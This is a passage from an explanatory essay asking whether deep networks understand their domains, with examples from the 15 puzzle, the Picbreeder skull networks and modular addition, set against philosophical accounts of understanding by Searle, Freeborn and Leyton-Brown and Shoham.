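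A network that lacks one particular model of its domain may still have another. Liu and colleagues describe the network that fits ellipses as a curve-fitter and the other network as closer to a physicist. But the ellipse-fitting network predicted orbits more accurately, and planets with a single sun do move in ellipses. It arguably has a world model too, one that is correct for undisturbed orbits but not useful for anything else.

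The 2025 study suggests that networks may learn only as much of the state as their training task requires. The researchers took a network that could predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. Many of its boards were wrong, yet they often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. Its original training had rewarded only predicting the next move, and it had learned enough of the board to do that. The gaps would show up in a new task that depends on squares that don't affect which moves are legal.

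### The 15 puzzle

Bhatia's small model of the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, shows how such a gap can stay hidden. He trained it on a million solved games, played by one "teacher" program from random starting boards, and tested it on 3,000 new boards. It solved 99.9% and repeated the teacher's exact moves on 2,996. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the solutions. One of its solutions took 88 correct moves, which would be very hard to produce without keeping track of the tiles in some way.

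Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from solved. The model made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did much the same with an already solved board, where it only had to output a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

Easy boards are rare in random data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training games would probably include none that started that close. In that sense, the failure is an ordinary case of distribution shift.

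But boards one move from the solution appeared a million times in the model's training data, because every solved game passes through one just before the end. They always came after a long series of moves, never as the starting position. The output of Bhatia's model depended on the history as well as on the board, whereas in a world model of the puzzle, a board is the same state however it was reached, and the same move solves it. The compression test measures this kind of inconsistency in the taxi networks.

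The model had learned to continue the teacher's games. On ordinary boards, this is indistinguishable from knowing how to solve the puzzle, and Bhatia remarks that one might even say a person who played this way understood the puzzle.

### Two skulls

A network's internal organisation can be poor even if all its answers are right. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking their favourites from a set of 15, which the site then varied to make new ones. Each picture was drawn by a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The researchers gave the second network the same architecture but random starting weights, and trained it in the ordinary way until it drew the same skull.

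Each unit's activity across all the pixels forms a picture, so the researchers could look at every unit in both networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and the later layers build on it. The trained network has no symmetry until the final output, as if it had learned each half of the skull separately. Changing some single weights in the bred network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing a weight in the trained network only distorted the picture.

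Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because knowledge of one thing, such as the shape of an eye socket, is split into disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, even in large models, and that superposition may be one consequence. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related point that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still imply different effects for the same intervention.

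Fracture doesn't cause errors by itself. The trained network draws a perfect skull because its training covered every pixel it has to draw. Errors should appear where training data are sparse, since a principle the network learned in one area may not carry over to another. Kumar and colleagues think they see signs of this in language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but each time it gave a total of ten for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but it failed whenever the hand belonged to an ape.

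These examples are suggestive at best, because they rest on a handful of tries and a single unreliable procedure for adding would also fail with some wordings and not others. GPT-4 answers the ducks and geese problem correctly. Kumar and colleagues accept that it may use one procedure for all objects, but think it may instead have learned more separate ones. If the hypothesis is compatible with both the error and its disappearance, testing it requires looking inside the model.

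They also discuss the objection that the trained skull network might look orderly if its units were combined differently. When they tried other combinations, and changed many weights at once in random directions, the disorder remained.

A more serious problem is the choice of task. Training on one picture doesn't reward a network for representing symmetry, because the network never has to draw another skull. Picbreeder's visitors probably liked symmetrical pictures and kept breeding from them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on trillions of skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical. They reply that there will never be much data at the frontier of knowledge, where people most want AI to help. That worry was reasonable in 2025, but models have since proved major theorems despite any fractures in their representations.

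A patchwork of methods can also be adequate. When one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59, it partly used a rough estimate that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. This would be a poor way to teach addition, but it does no harm as one part of a larger calculation.

### Why success can end abruptly

Suppose that a network relies on local rules that cover nearly every case in its training data. Let $u$ be the share of test cases outside their coverage, $a$ the network's accuracy inside it and $b$ its accuracy outside. Its overall accuracy is then

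$$A = (1-u)\,a + u\,b$$

An ordinary test draws its cases from the same source as the training data, so $u$ is tiny and $b$ has almost no effect on the score. If the 15-puzzle model failed on every board within 20 moves of the solution, its score on random boards would fall by less than 0.0001 percentage points. Someone who tried a thousand random boards a day would wait about eight years, on average, to see one of these failures. But if someone deliberately picks an easy board, $u$ goes from almost 0 to 1, and accuracy drops from $a$ to $b$.

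Bhatia's model failed on two of the 3,000 random boards, or 1 in 1,500. For someone who assumed that rate for every board, a failure on the easiest board would carry 10.6 bits of surprise. Most people would be even more surprised, because they expect the model to fail less often on easy boards than on hard ones.

Long tasks can break down suddenly for a related reason. If a system has learned only a patchwork of familiar routes, a wrong turn can take it somewhere none of them covers, which makes its next turn more likely to be wrong too. A system with a good map can navigate as well after a wrong turn as before, because it is still on the map. We would expect the same pattern if a system's understanding is fractured in Freeborn's sense, made up of fragments that are each reliable locally.

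Tests based on the structure of the domain can reveal such gaps, but more tests of the same kind won't. Bhatia sorted the boards by their distance from the solution and measured the model's accuracy at each distance. The rarest boards then counted as much as the most common, which made the collapse in accuracy on easy puzzles obvious.

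## What understanding requires, and whether unexpected errors rule it out

The 15-puzzle model solves nearly every random board but makes a mistake on a board that is one move from finished. Two people could agree on this and still disagree about whether the model understands the puzzle, because they mean different things by "understand". Philosophers have several accounts of what understanding requires, and these differ widely in how much errors count against it.

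### Accounts that rule programs out

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the book to look up which symbols to pass back. His answers are good Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. He was arguing against *strong AI*, the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and not against *weak AI*, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

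Freeborn sets out a common reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's argument does not depend on errors. The man in the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker, so Searle would draw the same conclusion about a program that never made a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) nevertheless uses a similar view to explain AI's mistakes. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, had blamed them on a lack of causal reasoning. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wanted systems with a built-in grasp of time, space and causality. Bishop thinks computers cannot understand anything, so neither causal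 reasoning nor this built-in knowledge would solve the problem.

A lack of understanding is a poor explanation of errors. A pocket calculator also computes, so in Bishop's view it understands nothing, yet it hardly ever gets a sum wrong. If all programs lack understanding equally, that lack can't explain why one makes more mistakes than another, or why newer models are less easily distracted by irrelevant details in word problems. Bishop may still be right that programs don't understand, but their errors don't support that view.

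Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning requires a link between words and something outside language. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable, and a very clever octopus that taps it. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in ordinary conversation. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across bears or sticks, so it has nothing useful to say.

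On this account, errors are evidence against understanding, because a system that has learned only the form of language should fail when a situation has no close precedent in its training text. But the argument applies only to systems trained on text alone, and Bender and Koller allowed that other kinds of data might provide the connection to meaning that text lacks. Many of today's models also learn from pictures. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, complain that critics who demand "semantics" rarely specify what would satisfy them. Freeborn suggests asking separately whether a language model understands language and whether that gives it any understanding of the world.

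### Understanding as an ability

Many philosophers now think of understanding as an ability. Henk de Regt thinks it centrally involves being able to work with a model in one's head and see roughly what follows, without an exact calculation. Others emphasise knowing what would happen if someone intervened.

The skin clinic with its rulers shows why intervention matters. Half of its photographs show malignant moles, and Pearl's notation separates seeing a ruler in one from putting a ruler there:

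$$P(\text{malignant} \mid \text{ruler}) = 0.9 \qquad P(\text{malignant} \mid do(\text{ruler})) = 0.5$$

A network that has learned only the first number will make mistakes once somebody adds rulers to all the photographs. On an ability account, those mistakes are good evidence that the network doesn't understand what rulers have to do with cancer.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham turn the idea of ability into an exact definition. They describe a domain by a set of questions and how likely each one is to come up. Every answer gets a score $S$ between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. If $q$ is a question drawn at random and $a(q)$ is the system's answer, the system understands the domain when, for example,

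$$\mathbb{E}[\,S(q, a(q))\,] \geq 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(S(q, a(q)) = 0\big) \leq 0.001$$

Understanding a subject requires a decent average score on questions about it and almost never giving a ridiculous answer. "I don't know" can earn a high score if the question is an open problem. Rare ridiculous answers are allowed because we accept that people who understand something have occasional lapses.

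Checking the second condition takes many questions. To be 95% confident that ridiculous answers are rarer than one in a thousand, an examiner would have to ask 2,995 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest also asking for explanations, since someone who explains how to carry digits has in effect answered many sums at once. This works well for people but is riskier for language models, which sometimes explain a concept correctly and then misapply it.

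In 2024 they concluded that language models met their standard only in very narrow domains, such as naming capital cities. They didn't think this limit was permanent, and offered the definition partly as a guide to building systems that would meet it.

### Degrees and kinds of understanding

Some writers doubt that a yes or no answer is possible. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the dispute over whether large language models understand language in a humanlike sense. According to Leyton-Brown and Shoham, the survey ends by calling for definitions of different modes of understanding, which might include one specific to machines.

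Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose three kinds of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections. *Conceptual understanding* connects the many appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, or keeps track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with the board. *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

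Beckmann and Queloz think that language models have some of each, mixed with memorised passages and crude rules of thumb. These mechanisms run in parallel and all contribute to the answer. In one study of logical arguments, researchers found a part of a network that handled the logical form correctly. But other parts responded to how plausible the statements were, so models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits, a bias similar to one found in people.

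A network can make an error of this kind even when it has learned the correct procedure, because something else can outweigh that procedure. It can also answer correctly without using the procedure. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success is a weaker reason to trust a model than it would be to trust a person.

### Freeborn's model of understanding

Freeborn's account also allows for degrees, and he designed it to apply to deep networks as well as people. A system $S$ understands a property $p$ of some target $T$ to the extent that it meets four conditions:

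1. Part of $S$ works as an adequate model of some aspect of $T$.
2. That model tracks $p$ without memorising it.
3. Stable *bridge principles* connect the terms of the model with the target.
4. $S$ can use the model to derive $p$, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so the model can be simplified or partly false. The bridge principles might include the convention that a certain token stands for a certain square of the Othello board. They have to be fixed in advance and apply automatically, so that nobody can make a system count as understanding by interpreting its outputs cleverly afterwards. The fourth condition excludes information that only an outside researcher can extract, for example with a probe.

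Freeborn illustrates the importance of bridge principles with two programs trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fits a curve directly to the planet's position in the sky over time. It captures some real regularities, but nothing in it corresponds to an orbit. The second has to produce its predictions from an ellipse whose shape and period it can adjust. It arrived at an eccentricity of 0.096, compared with the modern value of about 0.093 and 0 for a circle. Freeborn thinks the second program understands more, though he admits that he built much of Kepler's insight into it.

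Another of his examples is less convincing. He trained a network on numbers that define a doughnut-shaped surface, and the surface it learned had one hole, although the training data included no explicit information about holes. A separate program has to extract the surface and measure it to count the holes. Freeborn includes this program in the system at one point, but elsewhere describes the extraction step as the investigator's tool. If it is only the investigator's tool, the network does not meet his fourth condition.

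### The test for memorising

Freeborn's test for memorising uses description length. Let $L(D)$ be the number of bits needed to list the data, $L(H)$ the number needed to state a hypothesis about them, and $L(D \mid H)$ the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis compresses the data if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

In *modular addition*, for example, totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. If a clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, then 55 + 71 = 13. Listing the answers for all 12,769 pairs of numbers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "add, then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" is far shorter and gives all the same answers. A system that memorises needs more space for every new pair, whereas the rule stays the same length.

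Shortcuts can pass this test too. Listing the labels of 1,000 photographs from the skin clinic takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows how rulers correlate with cancer there can use a code that is short for the expected label and long for the other. They will need only about 469 bits plus a statement of the rule, which is real compression. But in a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture, and where half the moles are again malignant, the same code needs about 1,737 bits for 1,000 photographs, more than the 1,000 bits needed without the rule.

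For this reason Freeborn regards compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. He writes that a system with a shortcut "compresses noise rather than signal". "Noise" is a strange word for a regularity that holds for thousands of photographs, and the rulers would be the signal for someone studying how dermatologists work. His more careful statement is that the system must capture regularities that bear on $p$ and persist when other things change. If $\hat{p}(S, \omega)$ is the system's prediction in a situation $\omega$, and $\pi$ is a change that shouldn't affect $p$, then

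$$\hat{p}(S, \omega) \approx \hat{p}(S, \pi(\omega))$$

Somebody has to decide which changes shouldn't matter, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on one's interests.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is that deep networks often do understand things, but in fragments. Each fragment captures something real in its own area and does little to support the others. A small change in the input can move a network from one fragment to another, so it may fail on an input very similar to one it handles correctly. Some fragments follow regularities that exist only in the training data. The network's internal variables may also be unnatural for the domain, mixing several separate factors together.

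Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. A flexible network has ample capacity for a patchwork of solutions, training tends to find a patchwork before a unified rule, and once the loss is low there is little pressure to reorganise.

The hypothesis fits the uneven record of these systems, but it would fit almost any mixture of success and failure. Freeborn makes it easier to test by adding that pressure towards simpler solutions should help networks unify their fragments. He also thinks that much human understanding is fragmentary. For example, someone good at catching balls would probably miss them on the moon. If he is right, fragmentation alone can't rule out understanding in networks.

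### The second inference

To conclude from unexpected errors that networks don't understand at all, one needs a stricter account than Freeborn's. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. To understand a domain, a system must get it right across the relevant range of cases, or represent it as people do.
2. Unexpected errors show that deep networks do neither.
3. So deep networks don't understand.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is doubtful as a general claim about networks, because an unexpected error can occur even when a network and a person share the same features. Most people also rely on only one of the two standards in the first premise. In The Yale Review, Mitchell's argument from bizarre errors appeals to likeness. She claims that systems that make such errors may not understand as humans do, which is weaker than claiming that they don't understand.

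### Adding by rotation

Modular addition shows that likeness can't be a requirement. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, without giving it the rule. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

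The researchers then worked out its method. The network treats each number as a rotation. For a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$, so that adding 1 turns a clock hand by $k/113$ of a full circle. The network stores $a$ and $b$ as the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, then combines the two rotations:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It computes the sine in a similar way. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when turning the hand back by $c$ returns it to the start. Wrapping round needs no extra step, because a hand that passes the top keeps turning.

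One hand isn't precise enough, so the network uses five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. The table shows the results for 55 + 71 if all five count equally.

| Possible answer | Score with $k = 14$ only | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

With one hand, 21 looks almost as good as 13, but with five hands it looks much worse. Removing these five frequencies from the network left it able only to guess, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

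People don't add the way this network does. Someone counting hours on a clock face does something similar with one hand, but nobody runs five hands at different speeds and combines the readings. Yet the network's method works for pairs of numbers it has never seen, and for the same reason each time, so its use of cosines doesn't show that it fails to understand addition on this clock.

A sceptic could object that the network can do nothing but add, and Freeborn agrees that it shows no general grasp of arithmetic. But this objection is about how little the network understands, and a network that added the way people do could be just as limited.

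"Represent it as people do" is also vague about how much detail has to match. Other researchers had found that networks can add in slightly different ways, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both carry out the same abstract procedure. At an even more general level, a person and the network both add two numbers and wrap the total round. We could better predict where networks would fail if they worked as we do, which is a good reason to want such networks, but that doesn't make likeness a condition of understanding.

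### How reliable, and over what range?

The reliability standard is more plausible. We wouldn't say that a student who got most of the answers wrong understands long division. But the standard has to allow for human error. In Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, people with pen and paper got about 9% of the base questions wrong. If those answers count as ridiculous, people's rate of ridiculous answers is about ninety times a limit of one in a thousand. Leyton-Brown and Shoham leave the scoring to the examiner, who would presumably be more lenient.

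Human errors can also be systematic. Nobody concludes from people's mistakes about visual illusions that they don't understand length.

Whether a model counts as understanding something can depend on the range of cases considered. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model failed on 2 of 3,000 random boards, or about 0.07%. That is within the limit of one in a thousand, although 3,000 boards are too few to be confident that the true rate is below it. The model may therefore meet Leyton-Brown and Shoham's conditions on random boards, but it fails badly on boards chosen to be close to the solution. A range that included every case would disqualify people too. Newton understood a great deal about planets, even though his laws break down near the speed of light.

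Sceptics can rightly reply that some errors matter more than others. An error counts most against understanding when the ability that supposedly explains the system's successes should also have prevented the error. Anyone who can work out an 88-move solution by understanding how the tiles move should also be able to make just the last move. Bhatia's model therefore lacks the general grasp of the puzzle that its scores suggest. Misreading a blurred photograph would be much weaker evidence against understanding.

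A system can have the right method and still make many errors. Nanda and colleagues found that their network developed the rotation method, a general method for modular addition, before its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The rise came as training removed the answers the network had memorised. Until then, it got most new sums wrong. By Freeborn's fourth condition, it didn't yet understand, because it couldn't use the model it had. Someone else might say it did, like a student who understands the material but freezes in exams.

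### Replies from the sceptics

Sceptics can accept all this about human error and reply that machine errors are different. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which is why a short exam can test them. They can also correct themselves, as when someone who suspects an illusion checks with a ruler. Beckmann and Queloz think people have a distinctive ability to override their rules of thumb and look for a few principles that cover many cases. They see little central control in language models that would let a good mechanism override a bad one.

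That difference is one of degree, because models can find mistakes, though not dependably. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising AI-written argument. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because the models' errors aren't independent. In the earlier tests with unfamiliar laws of physics, models that had made an error usually failed to report one.

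People also depend on outside help to correct themselves, as in the ruler example. A model searching for a proof gets this help from the proof checker Lean. Freeborn counts an encoding or decoding routine as part of a system if it is fixed in advance and runs automatically. By the same rule, a built-in proof checker could be part of the system, but a mathematician who spots a mistake afterwards could not.

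A stronger reply is that a person who discovers a misunderstanding can often correct it for good, whereas a network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a correction made in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish *crystallised* understanding, which a model acquired in training, from *fluid* understanding, which it would need in order to discover a new principle while working on a problem. They think the evidence for crystallised understanding is better. Still, a person who could no longer form new memories wouldn't lose their understanding of arithmetic as a result, so permanent correction seems more important for gaining understanding than for having it.

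### The charge of anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people often hold models to human standards without a good reason. One of the two forms of this bias they describe, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that a method can't be general if people don't use it. They instead judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. A giant table of memorised sums fails this test because it can't handle a new sum, but an algorithm for addition that people don't use could pass.

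*Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability under test. For example, models often do worse when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to the two sentences. People also did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

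*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions a related double standard. Researchers often dismiss people's mistakes as slips that reveal nothing about their competence, but count a model's mistakes as evidence about its competence. They need a reason to treat the two differently.

One objection is that human minds are the only undisputed examples of thought that uses language, so we have nothing else to measure models by. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they think researchers should use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, without assuming that every kind of competence must resemble ours.

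The charge of bias is a good answer to the likeness standard. It is weaker against the reliability standard, because a hospital needs correct diagnoses whatever causes the wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes both this bias and the opposite mistake of reading human qualities into a model's output too easily.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

If a deep network proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not have persuaded Searle that it understood mathematics. The man in his Chinese room could produce proofs from a rule book as easily as he produces Chinese, and the proof assistant Lean checks proofs by manipulating symbols.

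On an ability account, the proofs matter a great deal. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the models can't have found the proof in their training data. They must have used mathematics in new circumstances, which is much of what ability accounts require. This is strong evidence against the view that such systems only repeat and recombine familiar text. We can't infer much from the proofs about how reliable the models are, because Lean checked their work and Alpöge guided them.

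Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Idrissi writes that if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he wouldn't be satisfied until he understood what made the answer true. This concerns people's understanding, which Beckmann and Queloz distinguish from a model's. Idrissi also describes weaknesses in the models. They can spend paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. They can also add an extra assumption to an argument or apply a theorem where it doesn't hold. He had seen little evidence that models could develop a theory over a long period.

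He published this in early October 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The strange new construction in that proof suggests that a model can invent mathematical ideas as well as apply known ones. It is less clear whether the model could explain the construction. People find it hard to follow, but that doesn't show that the model couldn't explain it, since a hard proof by a person can be just as baffling.

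### Facts and words

If both sides of these disputes had a complete record of what a network does and how it does it, some of their disagreements would disappear. The record would show whether the network has a general method, which cases it gets wrong, whether it can find its own mistakes, and whether it succeeds once someone removes an obstacle. Experiments have begun to answer these factual questions for particular networks.

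The record wouldn't settle whether 99.9% on random boards is enough for understanding, or whether a mind that never learns from correction can understand. These are decisions about how to use the word "understanding", though some are more useful than others. For example, a clinic choosing a skin classifier needs a definition that covers a range including the clinic's own photographs.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham are impatient with disputes that no observation could settle. When one person insists that understanding needs a world model and another denies it, they ask, "can we go have lunch now?" They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that two ideas with the same practical consequences are the same idea. Searle and Bishop would deny that the dispute is only about a word. They think whether a system has a mind is a further fact, which good answers can't establish. If so, bad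 answers can't show that a system lacks a mind, since people give them too.

The sceptics' point about self-correction raises both an empirical question and a question about what "understand" means. Researchers could give people and models the same tasks and measure how often each group finds its own mistakes, though the result may change with each new model. Whether a system has to find its own mistakes to understand depends on how we define the word.
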